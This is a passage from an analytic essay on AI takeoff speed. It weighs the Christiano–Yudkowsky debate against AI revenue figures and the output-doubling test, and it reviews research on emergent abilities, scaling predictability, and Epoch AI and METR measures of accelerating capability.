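| $131 billion (late 2026) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| $5 trillion | 20 | 5.4 |

So far the choice makes little difference. It would matter a lot if AI revenue reached several trillion dollars, because most of the calculation's effect comes from the range just below an upper limit that Christiano set by hand.

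Errors in the revenue figures matter less. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share, so their revenue figures are not strictly comparable. But cutting Anthropic's figure by a third would lower the ratio only from 3.2 to 3.0. Using revenue for the whole generative AI market, which You and Bye put at nearly $200 billion in August, would raise it to 3.5.

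Growth may also be slowing. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate has barely moved in two months and is about 20 percent below what the company expected. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it rose more slowly than before. The research firm Sacra, in its profile *Anthropic*, puts the increase at 47 percent over the previous quarter, compared with 144 percent the quarter before. You and Bye had already suggested that the surge of early 2026 might be temporary. AI agents that write software became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and customers rushed to adopt them, much as they had with ChatGPT three years earlier. After the rush to ChatGPT, OpenAI's growth fell from more than tenfold a year to threefold.

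The calculation compares only two views of takeoff, so it doesn't account for a lasting slowdown. If AI revenue leveled off at $1 trillion and stayed there, the ratio would be 6 in favor of gradualism, even though AI had become a large, ordinary industry and neither side's takeoff had happened. A commenter made a similar point in 2023. Christiano's argument, the commenter wrote, amounts to saying that Yudkowsky thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities) might have arrived by now and it hasn't. That is evidence for Christiano, but equally for people who think AGI is impossible. Christiano roughly agreed, as long as "by now" referred to a level of AI revenue and not to a date.

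### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody on his side had made the prediction that Christiano was scoring. Byrnes thought takeoff would probably be fast, meaning that less than two years would pass between when it was widely known how AGI could work and when runaway growth began. He considered language models ordinary software rather than an early form of AGI, so his belief about takeoff implied nothing about their revenue.

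Byrnes compared the belief to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't determine the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to treat the law as predicting a half-life anywhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust it less once somebody had measured the half-life. A physicist would estimate the half-life from other knowledge, and Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large their markets are.

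Christiano replied that a belief about takeoff speed cannot be separated from expectations about AI's impact before AGI. If AI short of AGI transforms the world first, takeoff is slow, whatever happens when AGI arrives. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect such AI to stay below some level of impact, and must become less confident as revenue approaches that level. But someone who had always been sure that such AI would earn at least $1 trillion and never $10 trillion would have no reason to revise their view yet. Christiano asked what principle could allow $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion.

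He could see one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems. A person might have independent reasons to think AGI is so close that weaker AI has no time to grow large. Another commenter thought this was Yudkowsky's position. On this reading, weak AI could earn a lot of money, but AGI would probably arrive before weak AI earned trillions.

Byrnes instead suggested that AI short of AGI might become as important as the internet, the automobile or the printing press and then level off. That would be an enormous effect by everyday standards, but it would not change how people should prepare for AGI. He also thought part of the range in Christiano's calculation was unreasonable from the start. The translation industry alone takes in around $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s, so he argued that no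 sensible person would have predicted that AI short of AGI would stay below $1 billion forever. In his view, gradualists should get no credit for predicting that it would pass that mark, and the interesting part of their forecast, an industry of more than $100 trillion, was still untested.

The formula's result depends heavily on where the range starts. If the range runs from $1 billion, rather than $10 million, to $10 trillion, today's revenue gives a ratio of 2.1. Starting it at $60 billion, on the grounds that AI could always have taken over an industry the size of translation, lowers the ratio to 1.2.

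Christiano disagreed that the early successes had been obvious. He thought it had been quite uncertain whether a network trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or write useful code, and he saw revenue as a reasonable indicator of how general such systems had become. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by language models should change their mind about them, but he did not see what the dollar figure added. If anything, he found $1 billion surprisingly low compared with an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year. His reply has held up poorly, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone now take in more than twice as much as the translation industry he used as an example.

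Byrnes's main objection has held up better. He expected language models to level off at a point where they mostly assist skilled people, though he said he could easily be wrong. He expected the decisive gain to come from systems that can keep working out new ideas without going astray. Revenue of $131 billion doesn't contradict this view, which he developed further in a 2025 essay. The calculation counts more against Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that he expected AI to have little economic effect before the end, although he blamed regulation and gave no figure.

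### How much a factor of three should count

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing weak thinking from strong thinking, where only the strong kind leads to superintelligence. Someone who accepts this distinction would judge language models by whether weak thinking could have produced their output, not by how much customers pay for them. The commenter accepted that recent events favored Christiano's view by a factor of perhaps 4, but did not see why this should visibly change anyone's behavior. Someone who had considered a fast takeoff by far the most likely outcome could update by that much and still consider it so.

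Christiano replied that a factor of 2 is about as much evidence as people normally get between realistic views on a messy subject. Ten such factors would bring a belief from 99.9 percent down to 50 percent, so people shouldn't ignore one or two every few years. He also wanted defenders of the division to describe tasks that language models would be unable to do, because the discussions he had seen were very vague. The commenter's arithmetic is right for somebody who starts out nearly certain, but that person needs a good reason to be so certain, and an unspecified division between two kinds of thinking is a weak reason.

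Rising revenue can also only count in favor of gradualism until the jump happens, and Christiano admitted that such one-sided evidence is odd. He imagined that Alice expects the world to end at a fixed time, while Bob thinks it could end at any moment before then. Every quiet day before that time counts slightly against Bob's view and never against Alice's, and only the end itself would favor Bob's.

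This is because his calculation uses only the level of revenue. In 2021 he said that slow growth in the AI industry would be evidence for Yudkowsky, and the industry has not grown slowly. The revenue record is therefore slightly stronger evidence for Christiano than the formula indicates.

### Investment

Christiano thought that spending on AI might be a better measure than revenue. Large technology companies may put most of what AI produces back into their own operations, and revenue depends on incidental details such as whether a transaction takes place within one firm or between two.

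Anthropic's spending is close to its revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which implies costs of about $17.5 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year. OpenAI is spending far more than it earns and expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, according to reporting that Forlini cites. These gaps between spending and revenue are small on a logarithmic scale. Even if AI spending were twice the two companies' revenue, the ratio would rise only from 3.2 to 3.8.

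Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of compute. Because this covers future purchases, it can't be compared directly with a year's revenue, but it is relevant to Yudkowsky's two thresholds from 2021, $50 billion for a single project and about $10 trillion for total spending.

Nothing has come close to the higher threshold. Whether the lower one has been passed depends on what counts as a project. Anthropic spends more than $50 billion a year, but that covers many models and serving customers, and Yudkowsky may have meant a single system. Still, one company's commitments now approach the trillions that he had almost ruled out before he set those thresholds, so his earlier prediction is close to failing.

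### The output-doubling test

Christiano's 2018 test requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. Output now grows about 3 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Even in the mid-1960s, when growth was unusually high, it was only around 6 percent. Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled in two. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9 percent a year, and there is no sign of that either.

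AI companies are still too small to change these figures much. You and Bye estimate that the generative AI market is around a thousandth the size of the world economy. If OpenAI and Anthropic tripled their revenue next year, they would add about $260 billion, or roughly 0.25 percent of world output, even if every dollar were new output. To raise world growth from 3 percent to 19 percent, AI would have to add about $16 trillion in a single year.

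Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's economic effect. Customers may get much more value from AI than they pay for, and national accounts can miss some of that value. AI can also raise output indirectly, through inventions or spending on data centers. None of this has yet raised growth close to the rate the definition requires.

A slow takeoff is still possible given enough time. If growth jumped to 19 percent in 2027 and stayed there, the four-year doubling would be complete at the end of 2030. Finishing earlier would require much faster growth, because the four years would include some that have already passed at 3 percent. To complete the doubling by the end of 2028, the world economy would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. To complete it by the end of 2027, the economy would have to grow by 83 percent in that year, nearly a one-year doubling. Anyone who expects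 superhuman AI to transform the economy by 2028 should therefore expect a fast takeoff on this definition, however smoothly the technology improves.

A commenter had pointed out this tension years earlier. If, for example, human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view would require world output to double during 2029, with another doubling before that.

The choice of four years and one year is somewhat arbitrary. Christiano had meant the threshold for a fast takeoff to be more abrupt than anything in economic history. But in one set of historical estimates, the research group AI Impacts found two occasions, around the agricultural revolution, when output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. Christiano conceded that he had been wrong. He suspected better data would smooth out the two jumps, but he no longer thought a ratio of four to one would look extraordinary.

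The definition also doesn't cover some outcomes. A commenter who tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's reasoning observed that a slow takeoff requires a year in which output doubles and, before it, a four-year period in which output doubles. Output may never double within a year if a catastrophe comes first or AI never becomes that powerful. In Yudkowsky's own main scenario, for example, the economy grows at an ordinary rate until everybody dies. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, but it doesn't count as one under a strict reading of the definition, because output never doubles within a year.

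### The 2025 argument about whether takeoff had begun

In August 2025 two forum commenters disagreed about whether takeoff had started, in reply to a claim that events had shown Yudkowsky to be badly wrong about how AI would develop. One asked what those events could be, since the old arguments about takeoff speed were mostly about AI far more advanced than any that existed. This commenter argued that takeoff had not begun by Christiano's definition, because AI had not visibly affected world output, let alone doubled it, and that there had been little chance to find out whether takeoff would be slow.

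The other commenter thought takeoff had begun, under conditions that nobody had foreseen. People used to define takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. That definition doesn't cover the programs that had been built, which fall short of AGI but have abilities that most people would once have taken as proof of it. They are better than most humans at some things and worse at others, and they were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

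The skeptic replied that Christiano's argument was about the state of the world, not the exact order in which abilities arrive. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expected AI that could push economic growth to perhaps 50 percent a year to exist some years before AI that could push it to 100 percent. In August 2025 the world was nowhere near the first stage. Anyone who thought takeoff had begun, or who expected superhuman AI within a couple of years, was therefore describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff, though the skeptic held neither view.

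This argument is sound, and another year of ordinary growth has made it stronger. AI has become much more capable since then, which makes it easier to defend the claim that takeoff has started but leaves less time for the years of rapid growth that Christiano expected to come first. Someone who gives up his output definition can still say that takeoff has been gradual in some other sense, but can no longer say both that takeoff is well under way and that it has been slow by his definition.

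### Christiano's reported change of mind

Christiano may have become less confident in a slow takeoff. In a 2026 discussion of how well Yudkowsky's predictions had held up, a commenter wrote that they had talked to Christiano a few days earlier and that he now thought a slow takeoff, by his own definition, was only 40 percent likely. This is a one-sentence, second-hand account of a private conversation, and the commenter gave no reasons for the change. The commenter cited the figure to argue that Christiano's lead over Yudkowsky as a forecaster was smaller than people supposed. Another participant in these debates has offered to bet at 2:1 that the central predictions in Christiano's essay will turn out false.

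If the report is accurate, Christiano has changed his view a lot. Alexander mentioned in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano used to give a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Applying today's revenue ratio of 3.2 would lower that to about one in seven, but it is hard to see how his probability of a slow takeoff could fall to the reported 40 percent without a fast one becoming more likely. He does not necessarily give a fast takeoff the other 60 percent, because he has always kept some probability for other outcomes, such as AI that never causes explosive growth or a government that halts growth before output doubles in four years.

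The two numbers need not contradict each other, because the revenue calculation concerns how much AI will earn before growth becomes explosive and the 40 percent concerns how world output will behave over particular intervals. An obvious explanation would be that Christiano now expects powerful AI sooner than he used to. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he would have little confidence in his forecast if events reached a critical point as early as 2025.

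The output definition was new in 2018. One participant in the same discussion remembered being asked around that time why a fast takeoff was implausible, and finding Christiano's meaning of the term quite different from the older one. An AI that improved itself to superintelligence in days or months before anything comparable existed had seemed implausible. A world could fail the output test and still be very far from that scenario.

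### Why revenue and output disagree

Christiano wanted an early measure in 2023 because he thought that, on either view, AI would have a large effect on total output only near the end. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years while remaining too small to notice in the total. Once it is large enough to matter, it will soon be larger than the rest of the economy. A slow takeoff in the technology then appears as a fast one in total output.

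For example, suppose the AI part of the economy starts at $100 billion and triples every year, while the rest starts at $100 trillion and grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | AI part | Growth of total output in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 trillion | 3.2% |
| 2 | $0.9 trillion | 3.6% |
| 3 | $2.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 4 | $8.1 trillion | 7.8% |
| 5 | $24 trillion | 16% |
| 6 | $73 trillion | 37% |

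By the third year, Christiano's revenue formula gives a ratio of more than 10 in favor of gradualism, but total output is still growing by less than 5 percent, which on its own would look like a moderately good year. Three years later, the economy is growing faster than it ever has.

In this example the takeoff narrowly counts as slow, because the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If the AI part quadruples every year instead of tripling, the one-year doubling begins about four months before the four-year doubling ends, and the takeoff counts as fast. Neither curve has a break, and in both cases AI earns trillions of dollars before the economy is transformed.

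You and Bye extend the real trend in much the same way and find that AI revenue would match the current world economy in about six years if it kept tripling. They call this extrapolation very naive, and no industry has ever sustained such growth. But the example does explain how the same facts can support Christiano in 2023 and count against him by the test he wrote in 2018. High revenue is evidence that weaker AI becomes useful before overwhelming AI exists. When revenue also grows very quickly, the rest of the economy has less time to respond, and a four-year doubling becomes less likely. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold in 2025, which is on the fast side of the line in this example. Since August it has grown at a rate closer to two and a half times a year. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn alarmed investors, but if AI goes on to transform the economy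 at all, slower growth would make it more likely to do so in the way Christiano predicted.

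## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly with scale

In 2021 Christiano said that if performance broke sharply away from the curves that relate it to model size, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Less than a year later, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Stanford published a long list of tasks on which this seemed to happen. Other researchers soon answered that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the tests. Later work suggests that some jumps are real and hard to predict. But performance can jump between a small model and a large one without jumping from one year to the next.

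### The 2022 finding

By 2022 developers could predict a language model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss had fallen along a smooth curve as training compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) studied particular tasks instead, and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it.

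The main examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" were eight tasks, tested on five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The models saw at most a few solved examples in the prompt and were not specially trained for the tasks. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights) and about 2 × 10^22 training operations, while LaMDA models needed about 10^23 operations. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

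Some ways of using models also worked only with large ones. For example, having a model write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to math problems only if its training had used more than about 10^23 operations.

People took this as support for the discontinuity view because, by definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extending the results of smaller models. The forum writer aog had previously argued against the idea that AI would suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, aog called the paper strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps, though not enough to resolve the debate, and pointed readers to the conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments and warned of "unpredictable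 black-box models with emergent capabilities".

One of the clearest jumps, however, favors Christiano in his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether better language models would need a new architecture. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded with about eight times as much compute and without the architectural change they had proposed.

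### The argument about metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring turns this improvement into a jump. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly toward 1. If the test counts an answer as correct only when all of its L tokens are right, and errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^L.

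For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The first two columns show steady improvement, but the last column alone shows a model that can hardly do the task and then one that usually succeeds. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

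Small tests make the effect stronger. A model that gets 1 percent of answers right will score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time, so a weak ability can look absent. Wide gaps in training compute between models have a similar effect, because nobody had measured what happens in between. The largest GPT-3 model used nearly 14 times as much compute as the next largest GPT-3 model, and the largest Chinchilla model used about 66 times as much as the next largest Chinchilla model.

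Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, the jumps disappeared. They then returned to the strict score with many more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

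They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence, and two metrics accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had reported. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. The paper doesn't compare the 92 percent with how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, which would make the figure more informative. In a more direct test, the LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they were measured with the Brier score, which is based on how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

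Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Networks that reconstruct small pictures improved smoothly as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

The paper argues only that some reported emergent abilities are illusions, and accepts that language models may have real ones. Public accounts of it went further. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, told readers not to worry about stumbling onto AGI, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". A letter in a 2024 newsletter, *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, cited the paper and also said people would have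 plenty of time to stop a dangerous development. The experiments showed that one can find a smooth measure after the larger models exist, but did not test whether there would be advance warning.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, which supports Schaeffer's account. But three tasks still showed a jump under scores that give partial credit. Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), pointing out that on one task, converting text from a phonetic alphabet, even the loss has a large bend that would have been hard to predict.

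Wei also replied that people usually want the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. This matters for takeoff because many valuable or dangerous tasks are long sequences of steps that must all succeed. For a 100-token answer, increasing accuracy per token from 95 to 99 percent raises the chance of getting every token right from 0.6 to 37 percent. Gradual improvement in underlying ability can therefore produce a sudden gain in usefulness, through the same formula used to explain away sudden gains in that ability.

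There is also evidence of thresholds that do not depend on strict scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's loss with its results on 12 tests. On eight tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. Those four were MMLU, a comparable Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

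Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, but the threshold remained. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that MMLU and another multiple-choice test still showed emergence under a probability score.

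Chance may also play a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models learn addition from different random starting conditions, their results fall into two separate groups, even under a continuous score. If large models behave the same way, two training runs of the same size could produce different abilities. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence, and that researchers still do not know which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

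### Predicting task performance

A smooth curve gives useful warning only if people can use it to predict which ability will arrive and when. The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't give that warning, because Du and colleagues found it by looking at models that had already crossed it. Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities when trained on the same data, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that those abilities can still be hard to predict. Gwern had made a similar objection when Barnett pointed to the steady trend in text prediction.

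In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later studied why prediction is so difficult, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, with the rest spread over text that is not among the options. It answers correctly. A larger model might give them 0.04 and 0.05, and so choose the wrong option even though it gives the right one twice the probability that the small model did.

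On one science benchmark, the probability of the right answer rose reliably with compute for about 90 percent of questions, by one measure of correlation. The share fell to about 40 percent when that probability was measured relative to only the listed options. Using the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore the relationship. This weakens the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting.

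Irregular results are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was noisy, showed no trend, or rose abruptly. The pattern could also change with the experimental setup. Results on one test of common sense followed a smooth curve in one study and an irregular one in another.

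A team at Apple was more successful. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments and related accuracy directly to compute with the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. They predicted the results of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those they had used to fit the formula. The average error on 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on math word problems. However, they fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. It can forecast how an ability will grow, but it needs the ability to have appeared first.

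More flexible methods can reduce the error further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve. A method can have a low average error over many tasks and still miss an occasional sharp rise in accuracy.

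Snell and colleagues attempted the harder problem of predicting an ability before any model shows it. They fine-tuned weak models, giving them extra training on a task, and found that the ability then appeared at a higher loss, meaning in less capable models. More fine-tuning data moved this threshold to even weaker models. They measured the threshold for different amounts of data and extrapolated down to the handful of examples in a prompt to estimate when models without fine-tuning would succeed.

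The method worked on all four tests, but it couldn't predict very far ahead. At the earliest, it could predict an ability using models with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear on MMLU and math word problems, and about half on the other two tests. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of coding problems using models with a thousandth of its compute, but smaller models already had that ability.

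These factors can be converted into time. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as it had for notable models, the best result (a factor of 4.3, on MMLU) gives about one year of warning and the worst (a factor of 1.9) gives less than six months. A factor of 1,000 would give about five years. If better algorithms also reduce the compute needed sixfold a year, the warning shrinks to between five and six months on MMLU and to between two and three months for the worst result. A company planning its next model could use that much notice, but it is little time for a government to pass a law.

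### Model size and calendar time

The graphs from 2022 plot ability against scale, not time. OpenAI introduced all eight sizes of GPT-3 in a single paper, so the sudden gain in arithmetic was a difference between models that appeared at the same time. A developer that increased compute fourfold a year would need almost two years to get from the second-largest GPT-3 model to the largest, and about three years to do the same with the Chinchilla models. The public might see an ability improve over a year or more if the developer released several models along the way, but the ability would seem to appear suddenly if it released only the last one.

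An ability can also appear suddenly without any increase in model size. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though it was smaller and used less compute. Wei and colleagues suspected better training data and design changes. Post-training can have a similar effect, as with the Claude Sonnet models, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the shift can be substantial. A curve relating ability to model size cannot rule out such gains, and they became important with the reasoning models and frontier jumps of the following years.

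Yudkowsky comes out slightly ahead on individual abilities. His claim that some trends would break upward unpredictably describes the emergent tasks fairly well. Christiano's test about performance curves is ambiguous here, because the curve for loss continued its trend while many curves for individual tasks did not. Christiano also offered to forecast any benchmark. The later research suggests that he could have done well on many benchmarks where models already scored above chance, but would have had trouble predicting when models would first do so.

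The findings are much weaker evidence about takeoff, because gradualists can accept sudden gains on particular tasks. The abilities in Wei and colleagues' list appear at between about 9 × 10^19 and 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, a range of roughly 28,000-fold. A developer whose training compute grew fourfold a year would take more than seven years to cross that range. If abilities keep appearing one at a time over such a range, AI's total usefulness can still grow gradually.

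A sudden takeoff would require many important abilities to arrive together, or one ability that mattered far more than the rest. The common threshold at a loss of 2.2 weakly suggests that abilities can arrive together, but the four tests behind it are two kinds of test, each in two languages. An AI that suddenly became able to do AI research on its own would fit the discontinuity Yudkowsky had in mind much better than one that suddenly learned to add.

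## Reasoning models and the frontier jumps of 2026

The takeoff debate is about jumps in capability over time, so sudden gains between small and large models do little to settle it. Two developments since 2024 are more relevant. The first is reasoning models, language models trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. After they appeared, measured progress in programming and mathematics ran two to three times as fast as before. The second is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too good at hacking for general release. It arrived about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, a very small lead by the standard researchers have applied to other technologies.

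### Measuring a jump in years

That standard comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is 100 or more.

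The group examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. In 12 of the trends, the jump was large and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. On average, about one new data point in 70 was a jump of this kind. These rates are upper limits, because the group chose technologies that looked likely to have jumped. It found no ten-year jump in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, although it had only two years of earlier image recognition results to compare with. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's Go program was about ten years ahead of trend, which would just reach the group's lowest threshold for a jump.

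A trend can also speed up without a sudden jump. After the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record rose by 164 miles per hour a year instead of 1.8, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all of them. The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used to extend the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially. If their growth had been hyperbolic, meaning that it was already speeding up toward infinity, it was only 11 or 13 years early.

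### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful attempt to find out whether AI progress has sped up. It uses four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the nonprofit METR, is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, in which models write programs that classify data.

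The indexes use a standard model from educational testing. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Fitting the formula to all results at once gives every model a single score.

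Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, which was the slowest of the eight; two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others; and a line that could break once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upward: a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. For the capabilities index, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. They then added one more result and repeated this until the data ran out. They mainly compared the curves by their error over the six months after each cutoff.

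On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models made a one-off jump to a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The broad result held whether the researchers used only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But on any single measure, some of the upward curves gave forecasts that were about as good. The study is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but it doesn't settle a question with very different implications for the future, which is whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

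The distinction between reasoning models and others is also not entirely clear. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and training models to write out their reasoning. The study can date the acceleration to that period but cannot measure how much each change contributed.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect. A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, converts the results into human working time, using a language model's estimates of how long each task would take a person. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June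 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 4.8 months throughout. That is nearly as fast as METR's horizon has grown since 2023, so progress on WeirdML was not slow, even though it did not speed up.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked on them. The olympiad results of reasoning models also come from these fields. Progress may have sped up much less on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly.

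### METR's time horizon

METR hires experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to complete tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

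METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks in January 2026. The time in which the horizon doubles depends on both the set of tasks and the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Both sets of tasks show the acceleration, but its size depends on which tasks METR includes. The revision lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57 percent and raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55 percent.

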